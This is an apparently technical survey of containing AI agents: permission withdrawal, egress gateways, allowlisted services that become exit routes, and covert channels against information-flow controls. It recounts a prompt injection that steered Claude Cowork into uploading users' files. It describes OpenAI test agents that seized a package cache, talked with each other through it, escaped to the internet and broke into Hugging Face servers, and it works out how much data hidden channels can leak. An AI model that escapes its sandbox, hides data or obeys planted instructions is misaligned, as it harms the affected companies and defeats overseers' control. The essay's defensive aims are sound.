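2. When the agent needs the second file, it asks. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a handle tied to that file, the permitted action and the current epoch.
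3. The agent reads and edits the file with the handle.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handle and removes it from the list of tools the agent sees.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

PORTICO closes or renews a permission only after a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO itself ran, a step in the workflow software or a person's decision. If the agent writes that it has finished the subtask or needs more time, PORTICO records the claim but does not act on it. This prevents a planted instruction from extending a permission by making the agent claim that it is still working.

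Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of withdrawing permissions by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them.

| Test after the subtask ended | PORTICO | Without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could reuse the old access | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden write succeeded, scripted test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden action succeeded, language model in control | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
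| Of these, network transmissions | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The two versions differed only in withdrawal, so the comparison shows that withdrawal caused the difference in results. It doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice, because agents in the tests were told to try. The evidence on egress is also limited to two cases with simulated hosts. The other systems in the study were baselines and variants that Santos-Grueiro set up for it. Rashidi finds the same weakness across the field, where researchers almost never test isolation and permission systems against one another on a shared benchmark.

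A third version used PORTICO's rules but let the agent see many more actions. It also blocked every old handle, so the protection came from the check at the time of use. This result is encouraging for an egress gateway, which can refuse a request but usually can't control what the agent sees. Showing the agent fewer options had no consistent effect on how often it tried something forbidden. In one set of tests PORTICO blocked 67 attempts and the third version blocked 84, but in another PORTICO blocked 48 and the third version 39.

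The restrictions made some tasks fail. Of 185 runs, agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. Without the option to ask for more access, they completed 21%. In another test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some contracts closed a permission too early, some offered no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask again.

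For the package downloads, the company could cancel the token when the installation program reports that it has finished. The ten-minute expiry then becomes a backup in case the report never comes. The report has to come from a program the agent can't control, because otherwise an agent trying to keep its access could withhold the report.

Closing a permission doesn't stop a request already on its way. PORTICO's tests handled one request at a time, and Santos-Grueiro notes that a system handling simultaneous requests must check the handle again immediately before acting. An egress gateway also has a gap between its revocation check and the moment it sends, which is longer if the destination is slow to accept a connection. A second check just before sending shortens the gap.

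### Short lifetimes and a dependable issuer

A company that uses short-lived tokens doesn't need a fast revocation system, but it does need an issuer that is always available. The table assumes 1,000 agents that each keep one token current, with 5 seconds of tolerance on each side. The last column assumes that the gateway remembers each nonce for as long as the token could work.

| Lifetime | Longest time a token can work | New tokens per second | Nonces at 200 requests a second |
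|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70 seconds | 17 | 14,000 |
| 10 minutes | 610 seconds | 1.7 | 122,000 |
| 1 hour | 3,610 seconds | 0.3 | 722,000 |

The second column shows the longest an attacker can use a withdrawn token if the gateway doesn't check for withdrawals, which is also the longest an agent can keep working if the issuer fails. With one-minute tokens, an issuer outage stops every agent within 70 seconds. With one-hour tokens, most agents could work through a ten-minute outage without interruption, but an attacker could also keep using a stolen token throughout it.

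A company can choose a different lifetime for each kind of permission. Permission to read public documentation can last an hour, since little is at stake and an interruption would be annoying. Permission to comment on a customer's case can last a minute. If a permission is single-use, the agent needs a new one from the issuer for every comment, however long each permission lasts.

Revocation only stops future requests. Once tickets.example has accepted the comment, the service may have emailed it to the customer and copied it into a search index and backups. The company can ask the service to delete the comment but has to assume that someone has read it. If the comment contained a password, the company needs to change the password.

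Irreversible actions need stricter control before they happen. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts agents' actions into seven classes, one of them for actions that bind an outside party, such as sending an email or making a legal filing. The system passes these to a person by default, because it cannot take them back and no budget can cover them.

Withdrawing an agent's access to a file doesn't remove the contents from the model's context. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that PORTICO has this limitation. If a coding agent read a customer list while it had permission, it can still copy names from that list into any comment it is allowed to post.

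## Permitted services that become routes out

Every service an agent may contact is a program with its own functions and often its own network connections. When a company lets an agent reach a service, the agent can use whatever it can get that service to do. For example, a company may have meant to permit only downloads from a server, but the server can also store files, forward requests or create accounts.

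### What the agent can reach

A *package cache* is a server that keeps copies of software packages from public registries, so that sandboxes can install them without going online. Suppose the coding agent's sandbox can contact a package cache and the company that runs its language model, and nothing else. An arrow means that one side can open a connection to the other:

```
sandbox ───→ package cache ───→ internet
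   │                               ↑
   └───────→ model provider ───────┘
```

The cache has internet access so that it can fetch packages it doesn't have yet. The model provider has it too, for instance to fetch web pages for a model.

If K is the set of machines the agent controls, the agent can send data of its choice to

R(K) = { y : there is an arrow from some x in K to y }

At first K contains only the sandbox. Each service the agent takes over joins K and adds its own arrows.

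| The agent controls | It can send data to |
|---|---|
| The sandbox | Package cache, model provider |
| The sandbox and the package cache | Package cache, model provider, internet |
| The sandbox and the model provider | Package cache, model provider, internet |

An agent can reach the whole internet by taking over one permitted service. The sandbox's rules don't change, and a firewall around it records only permitted connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if a workload can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can also reach everything that destination can reach. GitLab adds that any system that runs code behind an allowlist has this problem, including the machines that build and test software.

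The risk grows with the number of such services. If each of ten services has a 5% chance of containing a flaw the agent can find, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The graph also doesn't distinguish between customers' accounts at the model provider, so it doesn't show that an agent can send data to a stranger's account there without taking over anything.

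### An outsider's account at an allowed host

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had this problem. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected. Its allowlist includes api.anthropic.com because it can't work without Anthropic's service.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder through the Files API. The egress proxy checked the host name and allowed the upload because the host was on its list of permitted hosts. The attacker could then collect the files from the account.

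The security firm PromptArmor discovered the problem, and Willison (2026) wrote about it on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, PromptArmor documented it two days after Cowork's launch, and the underlying weakness was known before Cowork existed.

Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", yet the data still left, because the gateway never checked the account.

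Anthropic's fix is a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere, so these requests can't use those servers as a route to the internet.

Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Only the virtual machine has a record of which token it received. But a program that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy. To prevent this, a company could make the same check at a gateway outside the machine, as long as the gateway has a record of which token belongs to which sandbox.

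Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a capability grant, because every function at an allowed domain is open to attack. It had thought of its own allowlist as a filter on destinations, but by allowing api.anthropic.com, it had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

### How OpenAI's agents got out through a package cache

OpenAI's research environment used a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory as its package cache. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said the sandboxes could use the network only to install packages through the cache.

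Many agents in this case were stuck, and some looked for the answers outside the test, though nobody had planted an instruction to do so. OpenAI's technical report says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

The agents exchanged these messages through the cache, which they had turned into an improvised message board. They also got it to send requests to the internet for them. The report gives the following sequence:

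| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the cache |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the cache |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the cache |
| 4–5 July | The cache fails under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt cache online and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
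| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it discloses its role |

The agents expected Hugging Face to hold material that would help them solve the tests. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the agents' behaviour with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI also found that agents had used four accounts on four other services.

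Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and found no tampering with public models or datasets. The company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

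### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found agents using the cache to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

On 5 July, after the cache failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and blocked the vulnerable functions. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. But the people leading the response didn't know how significant the message board was, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The first internet access through the cache had come 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some of these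 early signals could have led to a faster response.

### The two kinds of flaw

The exit through the cache was server-side request forgery, with the cache acting as a confused deputy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the cache had internet access only for downloading packages, but agents made it send any request they wanted. The fix is to let the cache connect only to destinations its administrator has configured, whatever address a client supplies.

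NVD's *CVE-2026-65924 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records a flaw of this kind in Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't say whether this is the flaw its agents used in July. The Stack, a technology news site, says the agents got out through a different flaw. But OpenAI's report describes that flaw as part of an attack on OpenAI's own test system, which played no part in reaching Hugging Face.

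The agents became administrators in June because the cache did not properly verify a token's signature when it renewed the token. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) rates this flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and reports that it let ordinary users obtain a signed administrator token. A server needs to check the signature at every renewal as strictly as at first use. It should also look up the holder's current rights in its own records, so that a renewal can never add new ones.

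JFrog fixed the flaws that OpenAI reported. Its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of such repairs is now the leading factor in security. As the vendor, JFrog has an interest in that conclusion. The dates also don't support relying on speed alone, because agents were back on the internet two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt cache online.

Other flaws followed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warns of one in Artifactory that attackers were already exploiting in September. According to The Stack, the flaw gives administrator rights to people with no credentials. Even a company that installs updates quickly will have periods when its cache contains a flaw that an agent could find.

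### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked the sandboxes' access to the cache, and later removed the cache from this research environment. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. For certain tasks, these workloads may use a service that supplies stored copies of web content. Other research workloads can use that service to fetch live pages only after case-by-case approval.

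OpenAI now requires untrusted code to run in a virtual machine, with separate network controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines. It is also adding controls that prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI paused some training as well, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

These changes address the weakness the agents used in July, but they haven't closed every route. In September, less than a month after OpenAI announced the changes, one of its agents got past DNS filtering.

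### Comparing the repairs

The Cowork upload used an ordinary function of a permitted service, while the escape through OpenAI's cache exploited flaws in that service, so the two needed different repairs.

| Repair | Claude Cowork | OpenAI's package cache |
|---|---|---|
| Bind access to an account | Stops the upload | Makes agents easier to trace and cut off |
| Close functions that clients never need | Stops the upload if Cowork doesn't need the Files API | Stops the June takeover, and the July exit only if its flaw was in a closed function |
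| Limit the service's own outbound reach | No effect | Stops the route through the cache to Hugging Face |
| Verify signatures at every renewal | No effect | Stops the June takeover but not the July exit |
| Use a read-only mirror | No effect | Stops the exit through the cache and the message board |
| Watch for unusual use | Little to detect | Reduces the damage if someone acts on the alert |

Account binding solves the Cowork problem because the attacker needed a second account. In OpenAI's environment, many sandboxes shared one credential for the cache. Separate credentials would have let OpenAI identify and cut off a single agent, but an agent with its own credential could still have used the forwarding flaw. Account binding also has no effect on functions that require no login, such as the one the July message board used.

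Closing unused functions takes little effort. GitLab points out that a package installer only downloads files, so it has no reason to call the cache's administration, configuration or token-renewal functions. A gateway in front of the cache can enforce this by allowing only download requests for package files. The gateway should list what it permits rather than what it blocks, because OpenAI tried blocking the functions it knew to be vulnerable, and agents found another flaw. A list of permitted requests doesn't protect against a flaw in the download function itself.

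Limiting the cache's outbound reach works even when the flaw is unknown. If the cache can connect only to two package registries, the graph changes:

```
sandbox ───→ package cache ───→ two registries
```

An agent that controls the cache can then reach the registries, but not the rest of the internet. OpenAI's report contains good evidence for this repair. On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the cache, which had wider access. Agents later found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, so a stricter limit on the cache might only have delayed them.

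The limit has to be set on a separate firewall, because an agent that becomes administrator of the cache can change the cache's own settings. The limit also leaves open routes to the sources the company needs, which may include Hugging Face if the company uses the same cache to download AI models.

A *read-only mirror* goes further. A separate program outside the sandbox's network downloads approved packages and copies them to the mirror, which has no internet access and accepts no changes from sandboxes. Even if an agent takes over the mirror, it gains no new arrow in the graph. Agents also can't use the mirror to pass messages to each other unless one first breaks into it and makes it writable. JFrog similarly warns that agents can use a leftover upload credential to create a shared memory.

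With a mirror, the coding agent has to wait for any package that nobody has approved yet, and someone has to decide which packages and versions to copy. A mirror also can't replace a service that needs to answer live requests, such as a model provider.

A *web cache*, a server that fetches web pages for agents, may also let them change data on other sites, even if the company uses it only for reading. In a separate research task in May, OpenAI let agents browse through a web cache, and the agents used it with other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. The cache could have prevented this by refusing requests that change data and removing any login details agents supplied.

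Monitoring prevents a leak only if it leads to action before the data leaves. GitLab recommends alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of administration functions. These signs would probably have been visible at OpenAI, where the June alert reached the right people. But the people who receive an alert have to react quickly, since the agents compromised the cache in roughly the first half hour of the test, according to GitLab.

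OpenAI now also runs monitors that examine the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring, so catching the same behaviour in old records is weak evidence that the monitors would catch something new.

Monitoring would have revealed little in the Cowork case. Anthropic notes that once hidden text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. A monitor could have noticed an unfamiliar account key, but a proxy that detects such a key can refuse the request.

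### Was the permission too broad?

In one reading of these cases, the controls worked as built, but the companies had permitted too much. GitLab argues that existing controls still work and that companies need to draw up their lists more carefully. The Cowork case fits this reading well, because the files could leave without any program malfunctioning, and someone who had listed every function at api.anthropic.com could have predicted the upload.

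It fits OpenAI's case less well. Permission to install packages is fairly narrow, and the cache did things that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had intended. Nobody could have found an unknown flaw by rereading the allowlist, but a review could have found that the cache could connect to far more of the internet than it needed.

Anthropic warns about home-made components because, across its products, the standard isolation software held but the allowlist proxy it had built itself failed. OpenAI's experience shows that an established product can also fail if it has broad network access and agents can test it for weeks.

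A stricter rule would keep every service with internet access outside the boundary. OpenAI has moved towards this for high-risk work. The rule suits a test that needs nothing from outside while it runs, because the company can copy in the necessary files beforehand and disconnect everything else.

The rule is impossible to follow literally for an agent that has to comment on case 812. The agent needs a model provider unless the company runs the language model itself. The agent can also contact the egress gateway, which has internet access, so a strict version of the rule would exclude the gateway too.

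A company can still apply much of the idea by making the gateway the only such service. The package cache then has no connection of its own and requests each download through the gateway, using a token that allows only GET requests to the chosen registries. A firewall beyond the gateway limits which addresses it can reach, in case an agent takes over the gateway. GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet, and that applies to the gateway too.

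Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also trying to change how its models behave. In its early experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use.

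That is a large improvement, but a boundary for many agents has to withstand the rare exception. In July, agents that found a way out shared it on the message board, so other agents could use it without having to find it themselves.

Training also can't ensure that an agent recognises a harmful request. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the agent's files and network could have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user and looked normal.

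## What permitted traffic can still carry

A comment for case 812 can arrive at the gateway with a valid token, the right key, the right path and an unused permission, and still contain another customer's password. The person who reported the bug can read the comment. If that person also planted an instruction in the report, the attacker can get the password from the permitted destination and needs no other.

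### Counting the permitted messages

How much a message can carry depends on how many different messages the gateway would accept. If N different messages would pass, the choice among them can carry at most

log₂ N bits

A yes-or-no answer has two forms and carries one bit. A choice among four options carries two.

An encryption key of 256 bits is a typical small secret. A free-text comment of 4 KB has far more room than that:

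4,096 bytes × 8 = 32,768 bits = 128 × 256 bits

The comment could hold 128 copies of the key if the gateway accepts any sequence of bytes. If it accepts only 64 different characters, each character carries six bits, and the comment could hold 96 copies.

Suppose the company replaces the free text with a form that has five fields, such as the status and the affected component, with four choices each. The form can be filled in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, so it can carry 10 bits. An agent would need 26 forms to send the same 256-bit key (256 / 10 = 25.6).

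These figures are upper limits. An honest agent uses the space to explain the bug fix, but the gateway can't detect what else a sentence might encode. A company that assumes its agent may be following a hidden instruction therefore has to plan for the full capacity.

### Timing and the choice of destination

The timing of a message can also convey information. If an agent can post at any second within a minute, its choice of second can convey about 5.9 bits (log₂ 60). If it may comment on any of eight cases, its choice of case can convey three bits to someone who can see them all. Even permission to send one fixed message lets the agent convey one bit, by sending it or not.

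The gateway can reduce the information carried by message timing and order by sending messages at fixed times and in a fixed order, but customers then wait longer for replies. A single free-text comment can hold a key that would take 44 minutes to send through timing alone at one comment a minute, so it makes sense to restrict the text first.

### Message forms and volume limits

A fixed form limits how much information each message can carry. CapSeal's permissions, for example, can include a schema for the request body. But a form with even one free-text field can carry almost as much as a free-text comment, and without such a field, an agent can't explain an unusual bug. The company could use forms for routine status updates and keep free text for comments that someone reviews.

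A limit on bytes or requests restricts the total instead. The table shows how many messages three secrets would need:

| Secret | Size | Free-text comments of 4 KB | Forms of 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 1 | 26 |
| 10,000 customer records of 100 bytes | 1 MB | 245 | 800,000 |
| Weights of a large language model | 1 TB | 244 million | 800 billion |

A volume limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. With a limit of ten comments a day, the agent would need 25 days to send out the customer records and tens of thousands of years to send out the weights, but it could send the key in its first comment. To prevent that by volume alone, the company would have to limit the agent to less than 32 bytes in total, which is too short for most sentences.

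The limit also has to apply to the combined output of all agents that can read the secret, since each could send a part of it. Counting the uses of each token separately doesn't enforce such a limit unless the gateway also keeps a shared total.

### Scanning for secrets

A content scanner searches outgoing text for patterns such as card numbers or the fixed prefixes that some services put on their keys. It helps catch accidents, such as when an agent pastes a log that contains a password.

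A scanner can miss a secret that the agent has rewritten or spread over several messages. It also has no pattern for secrets written in ordinary words, such as the name of a customer who is about to cancel. Stricter patterns block legitimate work. For example, a coding agent has good reason to mention the identifier of the code change that fixed a bug, which looks like a random key.

Ma and Schmid (2026) argue in *SecureClaw* that once a compromised agent has unrestricted access to sensitive text, later checks can't prevent it from encoding that text in another form. Their system, SecureClaw, therefore controls both what the agent reads and what it sends.

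### Approving the exact content

SecureClaw ties each approval to one exact outgoing request. The approval covers an HMAC of the action, caller, session, inputs and context. Only a separate program can contact the outside service, and it refuses the request if the agent has changed anything, such as the recipient, since the approval. Committed digests protect a reviewed comment in the same way.

The result depends on what the reviewer notices. A person would probably notice a password in a comment about a bug, but might not know that a customer's name in it is confidential. Nobody can see information hidden in the agent's choice between two equally good wordings. Rewriting the comment in the reviewer's own words removes most of that hidden capacity, but it also takes up most of the time the agent saved. Ma and Schmid likewise don't claim that every request their policy allows is what the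 user wanted.

### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* records where a message's contents came from, whereas forms, limits, scanners and reviewers all examine the message itself. It attaches a label to data at the source and copies that label to everything a program derives from the data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels that state who may read the data and whether it came from a trusted source. When a program combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

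| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Bug report in case 812 | Support staff, developers, the customer |
| Customer list | Support staff, sales staff |
| Comment based on both | Support staff |

The customer can read case 812 but isn't permitted to read the comment, so the gateway blocks it. Unlike a scanner, the gateway doesn't have to recognise the customer list, because the label stays on the comment even if the agent has translated or encoded the names.

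The gateway must get the label from the program that tracked the data, because a misled agent could mark anything as public. Tran and colleagues suggest a check that considers the sender, recipient, task and labels at every step of a message's path, but they have not built it.

Labels are hard to keep precise with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced a given sentence. The safe rule is to give each output the labels of everything the model has read. Under this rule, once the coding agent opens the customer list, the gateway would refuse even a comment that says "We are looking into it." Researchers call this spread of restrictions *label creep*.

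### How CaMeL and FIDES work

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe CaMeL's procedure:

1. A planning model sees the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task.
2. The program calls the tools and stores their results in variables that the planning model never reads.
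3. A second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted text, for instance by summarising it.
4. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call.

A planted instruction can still distort the summary or affect which existing branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL's labels record both the sources that influenced a value and the components that may read it.

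FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each action after seeing earlier results. It hides a result in a variable only if reading the result would add restrictions to the planning model's context. If the planning model needs a fact from hidden text, a separate model can read the text and answer in a fixed format.

FIDES ranks these formats by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers (the least) to choices from a list to free text (the most). A policy could let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email decide whether to create a calendar entry, because the email then influences the plan by only one bit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its source. With either approach, the company would have to add up the information carried across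 answers, since 256 yes-or-no answers can carry an entire 256-bit key.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. The table counts the attacks that succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
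|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks even with an ordinary agent, but the agent then completed far fewer tasks. With the checks on, FIDES recovered part of that loss, completing on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1 model.

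FIDES failed most of the remaining tasks by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. The right actions depend on data the agent finds in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. Fixing case 812 is the same kind of task, because the agent has to read a stranger's report before it knows what to do.

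These results have two limits. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear. They also left the fixed answer formats out of the test, so the results don't show how well it works to rank answers by capacity.

CaMeL has a similar weakness. It writes its program before any data arrives, so it can't carry out steps that appear only in a document. Peters-Gill and colleagues still describe the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest, and report that on AgentDojo CaMeL was much more secure than marking outside text or hiding tools the task doesn't need.

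Scores measured under attack can make any defence look worse than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent cannot complete the task whichever defence it uses.

### Later attempts to recover the lost tasks

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its actions in the programming language Haskell, whose type rules can express a policy. A checker rejects forbidden programs before they run, and the agent can write further programs after seeing some data. This system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL across a range of models and attack settings.

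*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a planner that accounts for the policy when choosing steps. It completed more tasks and needed human approval less often than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without planning for them.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of the seven methods it was compared with. It kept the labels in almost all attack cases, but a system that drops labels based on an estimate can no longer guarantee that restricted data stays inside.

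Companies can also reduce label creep by changing how they divide work among agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model, using random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, and measured the share of calls that involved a sensitive label. Restrictions spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive calls. Using more agents also helped, but if every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 have 190. Even the best arrangement didn't prevent the spread, so the paper concludes that someone must also be able to remove labels safely.

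Labels can also be lost when agents divide work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL. The coordinating agent put text from a database into its instruction to another agent, which treated the whole instruction as trusted and followed a command hidden in the text. The fix is to send instructions and data separately and keep the data labeled. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The tests had no policies on where data could go, so they measured hijacked plans, not leaks through permitted messages.

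Even perfect tracking of copied data misses what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions, timing, or the length of network packets, and FIDES doesn't cover these leaks. If an agent comments on case 812 only when a certain name is on the customer list, a comment reveals that the name is there without containing any data from the list. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would essentially forbid the agent from sending anything public after reading anything confidential.

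### Keeping small secrets away from the agent

An agent can't send a secret it has never received. Credential injection uses this principle for passwords, and SecureClaw extends it to documents. When the agent opens an invoice, the gateway stores the original and returns a reference and a short summary. The agent can use the reference to ask to send the invoice, and the trusted program inserts the original only after the request passes every check.

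The summary still lets some data through, because the agent needs to know what it is working on. SecureClaw keeps at most eight fields or items from each group of data, cuts text fields to 512 characters, and replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with placeholders. Eight full fields hold 4,096 characters, as many as the ticket comment, so a key in a notes field could get through unless a rule removes it.

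Ma and Schmid tested the system with GPT-4o-mini. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in final answers and between agents, the share of cases with a leak fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.48% to 0.64%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70.10% to 60.82%. That drop in completed tasks is modest given that the system keeps most raw data out of the agent's reach, but this protection depends on the gateway correctly recognising which data is sensitive.

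### Volume limits around a data centre

Volume limits work well for protecting a language model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the weights are so large. Suppose a research cluster has to send out 10 GB of results a day and a gateway caps its traffic at that amount. Stealing a 1 TB model would take 100 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance. The thief might accept a less precise copy a quarter of the size, but that would still take 25 days, which gives the company time to notice.

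A cluster that serves customers needs a much higher limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes one with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, a token can carry about 17 bits, and the cluster's output can carry about 6.8 billion bits a second. Someone who controlled all of that output could send 1 TB in about 20 minutes without exceeding the normal volume.

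To reduce this capacity, an auditor can run the model again with the same input and random numbers, and compare the results. Small rounding differences between computers still leave some room to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per piece, based on tests of one open model. At that rate, the whole cluster could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to send 1 TB in 2.3 days.

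### The Oxford proposal to fingerprint a cluster's traffic

The auditor can make this comparison only with a reliable record of what left the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues' proposal, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published, describes a device that would create one. Its purpose is to help enforce future agreements on AI, so it treats the cluster's operator as the possible cheat:

1. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through the device.
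2. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message. Where it needs random values, the operator and the auditor generate them jointly, so neither can choose them.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else was sent.
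5. The auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation.

The hashes prevent the operator from changing the record afterwards, but they don't block anything, so the auditor may discover a leak only after the data has gone. The operator also has to keep the original data, which researchers estimate at most 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 processors. Hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

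Some capacity would remain. The times in this table follow from the researchers' worst-case estimates:

| Carrier | Capacity | Time for 1 TB | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, after replay | 40 million bits a second | 2.3 days | Less than 0.01 milliseconds |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window, on one link | 1,900 bits a second | 133 years | 0.13 seconds |
| Faked hardware failures | 1,000 bits a day | 22 million years | 6 hours |

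The order of packets from different connections could carry much more information, so the design would also fix that order and the number of packets per connection. Model output remains the largest gap. Software that gives exactly the same result on every run could nearly close it, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent systems that do this under fixed conditions.

Nobody has built the complete device. Optical splitters and suitable hashing hardware are on the market, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 billion bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at about 39 million bits a second. The design also needs guards and inspections to rule out other exits, such as hidden radio transmitters, and it doesn't limit secret messages sent into the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to stop every single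 bit in the traffic the design does cover.
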